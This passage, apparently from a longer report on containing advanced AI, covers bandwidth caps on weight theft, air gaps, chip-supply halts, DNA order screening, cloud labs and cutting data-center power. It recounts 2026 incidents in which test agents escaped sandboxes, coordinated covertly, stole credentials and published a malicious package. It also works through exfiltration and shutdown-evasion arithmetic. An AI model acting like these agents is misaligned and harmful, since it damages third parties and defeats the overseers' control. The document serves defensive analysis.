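| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 50 |

A cap of 100 kilobits per second protects the weights very well, but it limits the service to 50 people at a time, too few for a large company. The company could instead cap each server separately. A server that writes 5,000 tokens per second needs 160 kilobits per second, and at that rate sending 1 terabyte of weights would take 1.6 years. A thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could have each one send a different part of the weights and finish in 14 hours, but customers would get no usable answers in the meantime. If the thief hid them in 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 58 days.

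The cap therefore slows the theft, but somebody still has to notice it. Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes, which usually makes a model only slightly worse and would cut the 93 days to 23. A network cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a 1-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket.

Anthropic adopted such a cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing traffic from the computing environments that hold the model's weights. They are among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. The controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI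 Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the bandwidth restriction should help to detect theft as well as prevent it. C# Corner's *AI Safety Level 3 Protections Activated for Claude Opus 4* explains that the weights are so large that transferring them stands out from normal traffic. In its report on the protections, Anthropic said it expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

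A bandwidth cap can't stop harmful actions that need little data. At 100 kilobits per second, sending a one-kilobyte command to another computer takes 0.08 seconds. Research secrets are small too, and sending out 10 megabytes of training code would take about 13 minutes.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

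The tests measured how well models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and installed software through an internal package service that fetched packages from the internet. In its first statement, OpenAI called this a "highly isolated environment", but the agents could reach a short list of approved destinations, so it was not air-gapped. According to the technical report, OpenAI had tried to balance security against usefulness, because some of the work needed packages or web pages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used them to get out of the sandbox.

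The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they used the package service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

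OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that it didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, staff closed the known gaps and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

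The alert that exposed the breach came on 19 July, 11 days later and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't connect the two until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People had also seen warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue.

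Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused some training of its newest models. In August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, was still on hold. The company is tightening access to its models' weights and redesigning its networks so that compromising a single part isn't enough to reach the internet. It now has to monitor all training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants to make the shutdown automatic.

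American lawmakers responded to the breach by introducing bills. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European investigations of both companies could open in December.

### When the path was already open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. The tests ran in an environment operated by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

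The three cases involved different models. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognizing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

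A bandwidth cap would miss cases like Mythos 5, because a small package can harm any computer that installs it. Anthropic says no Claude model copied itself out in any of the cases, so a cap designed to protect the weights would have had no transfer to block.

The earliest incidents happened in April, and by late July nobody had noticed them, including the two affected organizations Anthropic had managed to reach. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised to monitor tests continuously and to check outside companies' systems more strictly.

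Anthropic regards the incidents as mostly an operational failure. This seems fair, because Claude had an open path to the internet and a false description of where it was. But Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, and then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. Such cases are also rare enough to miss in spot checks, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

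The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. It had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this was not a sandbox escape. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. Item-by-item approval worked as intended in that case, because the project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI warns that the margin of safety was narrow in several cases.

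AISI found the problem through an alert about unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Internet access now needs a specific justification in each test. This restriction is still necessary with newer models. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

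AISI also measures directly how well models can break through a network's defenses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that AISI spent five months building and securing. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time.

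Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that favored the models. AISI had turned off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no team was watching it. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they could probably do more than the test showed.

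So the test doesn't show whether a model could do this against defenders who fight back. Some evidence also suggests that very strong defenses still hold. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top class.

The result still matters for isolation because many test environments rely on the same controls as a company network, such as accounts, permissions and firewalls. An operator should assume that a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could get through all of these in a day if nobody is watching. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its agents in July.

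### Isolation as a standing limit

An air gap would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Saxe, an expert quoted by Scientific American, said OpenAI should probably have found a way to build one, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of its setup. An air gap looks feasible for this kind of test, because OpenAI could have copied the packages onto storage inside the isolated network and updated them by hand, with some delay whenever an agent needed something new. This would have removed the agents' route to the internet but not their message board. To prevent the message board as well, OpenAI would have had to give each agent its own copy of the packages and no storage that other agents could read.

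Operators also have to check that the isolation exists. Anthropic and Irregular could have discovered their mistake by trying to reach an outside address from each machine before the tests began, which takes almost no effort. An AI can't reconnect a cable that has been removed, and a missing cable is easier to check than a long list of firewall rules.

An isolated AI can still learn about the people around it. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such knowledge would help an AI persuade people to let it out, which was Bostrom's main worry about boxing.

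A bandwidth cap is most useful when the model is large and the operator notices problems quickly. If a theft went unnoticed for 11 days, a cap of 1 megabit per second would let out 119 gigabytes, about an eighth of a 1-terabyte model. A cap of 100 kilobits per second would let out 12 gigabytes, which is only about 1% of the large model but close to the size of a small one such as gpt-oss-20b. The cap also must be on a separate device that the AI can't control. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster, so they could probably have changed a limit set by software inside it.

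Developers can't isolate the models they sell in the same way, so an air gap suits training, dangerous tests and models that a company has decided not to release. Even for these uses, a company that isolates its research while its rivals don't may fall behind. OpenAI says its new security work has brought significant costs and delays.

For agents that customers use, it makes more sense to allow routine traffic to approved destinations and require a person's approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing software, opening an account or writing to a stranger. If one request in a thousand needs approval, the thousand agents in the earlier example need three reviewers instead of 3,000. Mythos 5 had to open an email account and a registry account before it could publish its package, so a reviewer would have had three chances to stop it.

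## Limiting access to chip factories, laboratories and other manufacturing

An AI that can send messages can also order physical goods. Firms around the world will make a circuit board, a metal part or a piece of DNA from an uploaded file and ship it to whoever pays. A government might therefore want to limit what an AI can have made. It might also want to stop the supply of new AI chips to all buyers. These aims need very different measures. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments could stop production outright. The other goods come from thousands of firms that mostly do useful work, so somebody has to check their orders one at a time.

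### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs AI chips but doesn't own the factories that make them. Most of its processors come from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon discs with lithography machines, which work a bit like projectors, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it.

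| Step | Main suppliers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with optics from Zeiss in Germany | None on the market |
| Processors | TSMC | Samsung and Intel, somewhat behind; SMIC in China, further behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Chinese companies are developing their own |

If Anyone Builds It expects that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to copy this supply chain. It therefore describes stopping AI chip production as simple. Governments would order a few companies to stop, then monitor the key suppliers in case somebody tried to build a secret supply chain. The factories could keep making phone chips, because inspectors can tell those from AI chips. The website says all this is a first draft by people who aren't experts in international law.

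I think halting chip production would be technically simple but politically difficult. SMIC already makes AI processors with older lithography machines, though at higher cost and in smaller numbers. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. If only the United States and its allies stopped production, China would become the main supplier of new AI chips, so an effective halt would need China's agreement.

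### What a halt would achieve

A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so new chips would keep arriving for a while after an order to stop. After that, the world would have only its existing stock. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips, which gives a rough idea of its size. If each runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, together they could perform 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's proposed limit for one AI system, in 14 hours.

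A halt would slow AI progress but not end it. Chips would stop getting better, and extra spending would mostly raise the price of old ones. *From AGI to ASI* assumes that software improvements provide a threefold gain each year. That gain would continue, at least at first, although researchers might find improvements more slowly with less hardware for experiments.

Companies usually write off AI servers over five or six years, largely because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A halt in chip production would remove that reason, so companies might use their old chips for longer, though some would fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, and faulty memory on the chips interrupted it another 72 times. Those 220 interruptions are equal to 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year.

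If all of those faults had destroyed a chip, half the world's stock would fail in a little over seven years, and nearly 8 million chips would still work after ten. Actual losses would probably be smaller because technicians can fix many faults, although chips may fail more often as they age. If software improvements tripled what a chip could do each year, each surviving chip could do about 59,000 (3^10) times as much after ten years.

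For this reason, halting production would not be enough on its own. If Anyone Builds It also proposes tracking existing chips, keeping them in inspected data centers and restricting research on more efficient software. It concedes that inspectors would need physical access to today's chips, because these lack the security features needed for reliable remote checks.

Some advocates would go further and dismantle the supply chain. Governments would buy out the companies, shut their factories and pay a premium to anyone who handed in an unregistered chip. They argue that consumers would lose little because phones and laptops have barely improved in a decade, but the same factories make the processors for new devices and supply many other industries. Closing only the AI lines would achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost, as long as inspectors could keep them closed.

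A ban on new data centers is a weaker measure with more political support, at least in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium. Leahy and Alfour oppose such a ban in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, even though their organization, ControlAI, campaigns for a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence. They argue that American companies would respond by spending more on algorithms, running better models in their existing data centers, and building new data centers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, while Chinese companies would carry on as before.

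They illustrate the effect of better algorithms with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It may have cost about $43,000 to train, and training an equivalent model now costs $73, nearly 600 times less. Part of that drop comes from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms.

A ban in one country wouldn't prevent superintelligence, but it could delay it, because companies would need time to find land, power and permits elsewhere. A halt to chip production would address relocation much better, since a data center in the Emirates needs the same chips as one in Texas. Leahy and Alfour prefer an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to give up an advantage first.

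### Checking orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA is the physical product that worries people most. A laboratory can order genes by sending a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, and skilled virologists have built whole viruses from pieces made this way. An AI could send such a file as easily as a person could. Governments and companies therefore try to stop dangerous orders at the point where the DNA is made.

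Screening has two parts. Order screening uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones, so many matches are false alarms and a specialist has to review them. In customer screening, the supplier checks that the buyer exists, works where they claim to work and has a reason to want the material. If the buyer's answers are not credible, the supplier should refuse the order and report it.

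Very short DNA sequences are hard to screen. There are only about a million (4^10) sequences of 10 letters, so almost any of them will appear thousands of times in the 3 billion letters of the human genome. There are about 10^30 (4^50) sequences of 50 letters, so a match by chance is practically impossible.

On 5 November 2026 the White House set a 50-letter threshold for screening synthetic DNA orders in a new national policy. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's requirements. Anyone who gets federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 letters with a tool verified by the US standards agency NIST, check its customers, report flagged orders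 and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The same rules apply to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't approved, apart from limited offline use. This closely resembles a hardware-enabled mechanism for AI chips and has the same main weakness. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, points out that laboratories already own many machines without this feature and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

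The largest gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. Of the three American biosecurity experts 王 quotes, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and Drew Endy of Stanford welcome the policy as progress, but Esvelt warns that a determined buyer could still get around the length threshold, and Endy isn't sure that NIST will get enough money for the work. The third, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and notes that people can alter pathogens without synthetic DNA.

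Congress could extend the rules to everyone. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

Other countries are mostly further behind, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe.

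| Place | Rules for DNA orders | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, fully in force from October 2027 | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers they use |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 and fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
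| New Zealand | Bill stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if it passes |
| China and India | No national rules | Nobody, though some large Chinese suppliers say they screen |

Mehta and Hopkins think American rules on screening synthetic DNA orders could have effects well beyond the United States. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The current policy will have a smaller effect because it leaves out private buyers.

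Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. This share understates how many orders get checked, because the large suppliers mostly do screen. They also cite a more worrying result, that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus ordered by a made-up organization with no laboratory, including 12 of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the industry's own screening association.

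So more suppliers need to screen, and their screening has to work. The most valuable part of the American policy may therefore be that NIST will test suppliers and screening tools with its own staged attacks. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has set 2030 goals for both how many suppliers screen and how well they do it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for suppliers to reveal little about which orders each of them would let through, so that an attacker can't pick the weakest.

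### Remote laboratories and contract firms

DNA in a tube does nothing until someone works with it. An AI can't physically do that work, but it could hire a cloud laboratory, where robots and a few staff carry out experiments that customers write in software. Customers receive data or samples without visiting.

Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, interviewed 21 laboratory operators, industry staff and biosecurity experts about what automated laboratories could make if misused. They found that American rules depend mainly on what a laboratory knowingly handles. A laboratory that keeps only harmless organisms can fall outside the rules even if its equipment could make dangerous ones.

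They propose classifying each automated laboratory by the worst thing it could produce if an attacker fully controlled it. A laboratory that can't handle living material needs no special measures. One that can handle it should check its customers' identities and screen the DNA used in their experiments. A laboratory that could make a pathogen should also check the entire experiment for risky techniques and sequence all incoming biological material. In the highest tier, staff would also sequence all biological material that leaves.

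These checks only work on an AI that uses the laboratory as a customer. An AI might instead break into the laboratory's computers, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's simulated company network suggests that this is plausible. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes how a rogue AI that controlled a cloud laboratory could rewrite several customers' experiments to create harmful products, with no expert present to notice. Smith and colleagues would therefore keep the most capable laboratories' information systems off the internet.

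Export controls don't fit cloud laboratories well either. They apply when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border, but a foreign customer of a cloud laboratory may receive only measurements. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, uses these laboratories as an example of how new technologies can develop in ways that such rules don't cover.

The risk from automated laboratories looks small for now. The forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* finds only a handful that take outside customers, in response to a podcast guest's estimate of "dozens, maybe a hundred". Contracts with one of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly start above $250,000 a year. New customers have to adapt their experiments to the laboratory's software with help from its staff, who will ask what the experiments are for. In one project, GPT-5 helped direct thousands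 of protein experiments at the company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut costs by 40%, but Ginkgo's engineers still had to adjust the chemicals by hand. Smith and colleagues also think most automated laboratories couldn't produce anything seriously harmful today, though nobody has formally tested this.

Contract research organizations, where human scientists do experiments for clients, are a greater concern in the forum post. These scientists can handle unusual jobs that a robot could not. A scientist is also more likely than a robot to question a request, but may not recognize a harmful project from one small part of it.

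Contract factories are even harder to screen. Online services will machine a part or assemble a circuit board from a design file, and they have no database of dangerous designs to check it against. A pump or a metal housing can be used in almost anything. Export controls cover some specialized equipment, but a supplier would mostly have to rely on knowing its customer. An AI that worked through an ordinary company with real staff and a bank account would look like any other customer.

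### Would a few orders be enough?

People disagree sharply about how much protection these limits offer. Yudkowsky expects very little. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, he describes a superintelligence that emails DNA sequences to a company, receives proteins made from them, and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know their purpose to mix them. The proteins assemble into tiny machines that can build more advanced ones, so the AI no longer needs human factories.

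Order screening would do little to prevent this. The software checks orders against a database of known dangers and their relatives, and a machine made of entirely new proteins might not resemble anything in it. Zakaria and colleagues note that AI tools can already design proteins that do the same job as known ones but look different to the software. Customer checks are more likely to work, but the AI in Yudkowsky's story could order through a real scientist. The current rules are mainly meant to stop people who want to make known pathogens.

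The main question is whether an AI could design such machines without much trial and error. Suppose the plan has ten new steps, each with a 90% chance of working the first time. The whole plan then has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of working. If each step has a 50% chance, the plan's chance falls to 1 in 1,024. An AI that can test and repeat each step has far better odds, but at 50% per attempt it would need about 20 attempts in total. At two weeks per order, that would take about nine months, during which a supplier or a hired technician could become suspicious.

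Evidence from today's AI systems is mixed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is now nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements for much of biology, so it has replaced a lot of slow experimental work. When researchers used an AI model called Evo to design viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of the roughly 300 designs they tested worked. That success rate, about one in twenty, is impressive for a new kind of design, but it is still low, and the researchers were varying something that already exists in nature. A superintelligence could do much better, though nobody knows whether it could get a whole new technology right with only a few orders.

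People on the other side of the dispute stress how much an AI depends on human industry. Few factories can build arbitrary products, as the LessWrong commenter's example of a captured Ford plant illustrates. More importantly, people supply the electricity, cooling and replacement chips an AI needs. If everybody died, gas and coal plants would run out of fuel, nobody would repair the grid, and most data centers would probably lose power within days or weeks. Solar panels could keep a few running for longer, but their chips would gradually fail. Replacing the chips would take mines, chemical plants, TSMC, ASML and thousands of smaller suppliers.

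I find this a convincing reason to think a sensible AI wouldn't kill everyone early on, but a much weaker reason to feel safe. An AI could gain control while people kept working for it, for wages or under threat, and most of them might not know whom they were working for. It could also behave well for years until machines could replace them.

### How the dependence could end

*The industrial explosion*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, describes how machines could take over industry in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple what firms get from their workers, and people who lose office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes could increase physical output roughly tenfold without any new robots. In the second stage, robots do all the physical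 work, including making more robots. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves far faster than any factory could.

Forethought estimates that at the start of the robot stage, the number of robots would double in about a year. One of its methods is to calculate how long American manufacturing takes to produce goods worth as much as its own buildings and equipment. In 2022 the sector added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. AI management might shorten that two- to fourfold, while other corrections lengthen it again. The estimate is rough because no factory has ever copied itself, but it is reasonable as an order of magnitude.

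The doublings would then get faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From the experience of other industries, *The industrial explosion* expects that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling takes time T and every k doublings cut the doubling time in half, the total time for a very long run of doublings approaches

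k × T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 × k × T.

If T is one year, this comes to two years for k = 1, six years for k = 3 and ten years for k = 5. In that time, the number of humanoid robots could grow from 100,000, which is more than anyone had built when Forethought wrote, to about 100 trillion, which Forethought thinks is the most that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power.

The formula must eventually fail, because doubling times can't shrink to zero. Forethought suggests a floor of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, and its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that factories running on solar power would double more slowly. A solar panel today takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, which limits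 how fast a factory that powers its own growth can expand. If better panels cut the minimum doubling time to six months, the 30 doublings would take 16.5 years with k = 3, rather than six.

But the dependence on people would end long before then. Suppose, for illustration, that it took ten million robots to keep the necessary mines, power plants and chip factories running, though the true number might be far higher or lower. Growing from 100,000 robots to ten million takes fewer than seven doublings, or about four and a half years with k = 3 and a first doubling of one year. The slow solar panels would add only a few weeks.

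Robots in late 2026 are useful in factories but far from able to run one by themselves. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept, and a robot that fails one time in 25 still needs a person nearby. The same month, Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Neither test included anything like repairing a lithography machine or a power station, which takes much longer sequences of work.

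Governments could deliberately preserve this dependence on human workers, for example by requiring power stations and chip factories to have human staff and physical controls that only they can operate. This would be cheap today, because those places need staff anyway, but it would become expensive as robots improved. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in an industrial explosion, and whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in one. A country that required human workers while a rival automated could fall behind in wealth and weapons, so it would have to persuade the rival to require them too.

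## Cutting the power to a running system

People still run the power stations and the grid, so in principle they can switch off any AI system that depends on them. Cutting the power is physically easy if a dangerous system runs in one known building. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because somebody can just unplug a cable. But data center engineers have worked for decades to make sure a power failure doesn't stop the computers. Anyone trying to stop them deliberately has to get around those protections, find the right building, and have the authority to act.

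### From the grid to the chip

A large data center takes power from the grid at more than 100,000 volts. Transformers in its own substation lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers, divides the current among the buildings. Each building has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over almost instantly when the grid fails. From there the current goes to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and reaches the chips at about one volt. Backup generators usually connect at the switchgear, between the grid and the batteries.

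| Where the cut happens | Who can make it | How fast | What else goes dark | Do the chips stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid line or utility substation | The utility | Under a second once someone gives the command | Neighbors on the same line | Not if the site has backup |
| The site's own substation | Data center staff, sometimes the utility | Seconds | Every tenant on the campus | Not if the site has backup |
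| Generators and switchgear | Data center staff | Minutes, as a site may have dozens of generators | The whole building, including its cooling | Once the batteries are empty |
| UPS output | Data center staff, or anyone at an emergency button | Immediately | One computer room | Yes |
| Rack or server | Staff by hand, or an administrator over the network | Immediately | One rack or server | Yes |

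A cut between the grid and the batteries triggers the backup, so the grid connection that "pulling the plug" suggests is the least effective place to cut. A cut between the batteries and the servers bypasses the backup.

Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit to protect people from fire and electric shock. It disconnects the servers from the grid and the batteries, and usually stops the air conditioning too. The American electrical code requires one only if the builder uses an optional set of looser wiring rules, and many operators avoid those rules because they fear accidental shutdowns. In January 2005, a customer at a shared data center in Seattle pressed the button by mistake and took down the blogging site LiveJournal, whose servers were in the same building.

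Without such a button, cutting the power can take hours. When a data center of the French company OVHcloud burned in Strasbourg in March 2021, the site had no general cut-off, and the local fire service reported that isolating the electricity took about three hours. The owner was cooperating in that case, so officials should expect to need longer when an owner resists.

Administrators can also switch off servers by remote command, which is quick but relies on software. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July, and a system with that kind of access might block the command or make a running server appear to be off. Opening a breaker by hand avoids this weakness, but staff have to open many breakers to stop a model that runs on many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across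 so many computers that there is no single plug to pull.

### Batteries, diesel and gas

UPS batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, longer than the 10 seconds to a minute that diesel generators need to start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Many sites store enough for one to three days and have contracts for more.

A diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 100 megawatts needs 27,000 liters an hour. If the site stores enough fuel for two days, about 1.3 million liters, it then needs a 30,000-liter tanker every 67 minutes, and police could easily stop the trucks at the gate. But sending a 1-terabyte model over a gigabit link takes only 2.2 hours, so the model could be copied elsewhere long before the stored fuel runs out. Officials should therefore disconnect the network first, because cutting only the grid connection would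 warn the system without stopping it.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid. A well-documented case of this kind occurred in Northern Virginia in July 2024, when a fault on a high-voltage line caused six short voltage dips in under 90 seconds. Protective equipment at about 60 data centers switched them to their own power. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, but the computers mostly kept running. If an official had ordered the utility to disconnect those sites, the result would have been much the same.

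Some AI sites have no backup power for their chips. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, so some developers accept an occasional outage to save money. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the AI chips at its new Atlanta site would have no backup generators or UPS batteries because the local grid was so reliable. A grid cut there would stop the chips at once. Backup equipment can also fail. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that rapid swings in the chips' power use cause batteries and generators to malfunction or wear out, but such failures are not a reliable basis for a shutdown plan.

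A growing number of sites generate their own electricity all the time. xAI set up as many as 35 gas turbines to get its Colossus data center running quickly, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) notes that by October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers. They won't build all of it, but Energy Central estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could end up powering American data centers. Even that would run a lot of computing that no electric utility could switch off.

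Somebody can close a valve on the gas pipeline instead. This may work faster than waiting for diesel to run out, because few sites store gas. Take a 946-megawatt plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. It burns about 62 cubic meters of gas per second. If the nearest valve is 10 km away on a pipe 60 cm wide, and the turbines keep working until the pressure falls from 50 atmospheres to 30, the gas left in the pipe is worth

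2,830 m³ × 20 ÷ 62 m³ per second ≈ 910 seconds,

or about 15 minutes. A plant with its own diesel reserve would last longer. Closing the valve would involve a gas company and a separate set of rules, and other customers on the pipe might lose their heating.

Suddenly cutting power to a big data center can also endanger other customers' electricity supply. Power stations have to match demand from second to second, so if a large customer disconnects, voltage and frequency rise and other equipment may shut off to protect itself. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that the grid withstood a sudden loss of roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia. But NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, warns in the same article that a similar incident at a cluster of supersize data centers could cause widespread outages. NERC called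 the Virginia event a "five alarm fire", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, puts the danger point for its own grid at a sudden loss of about 2,600 megawatts.

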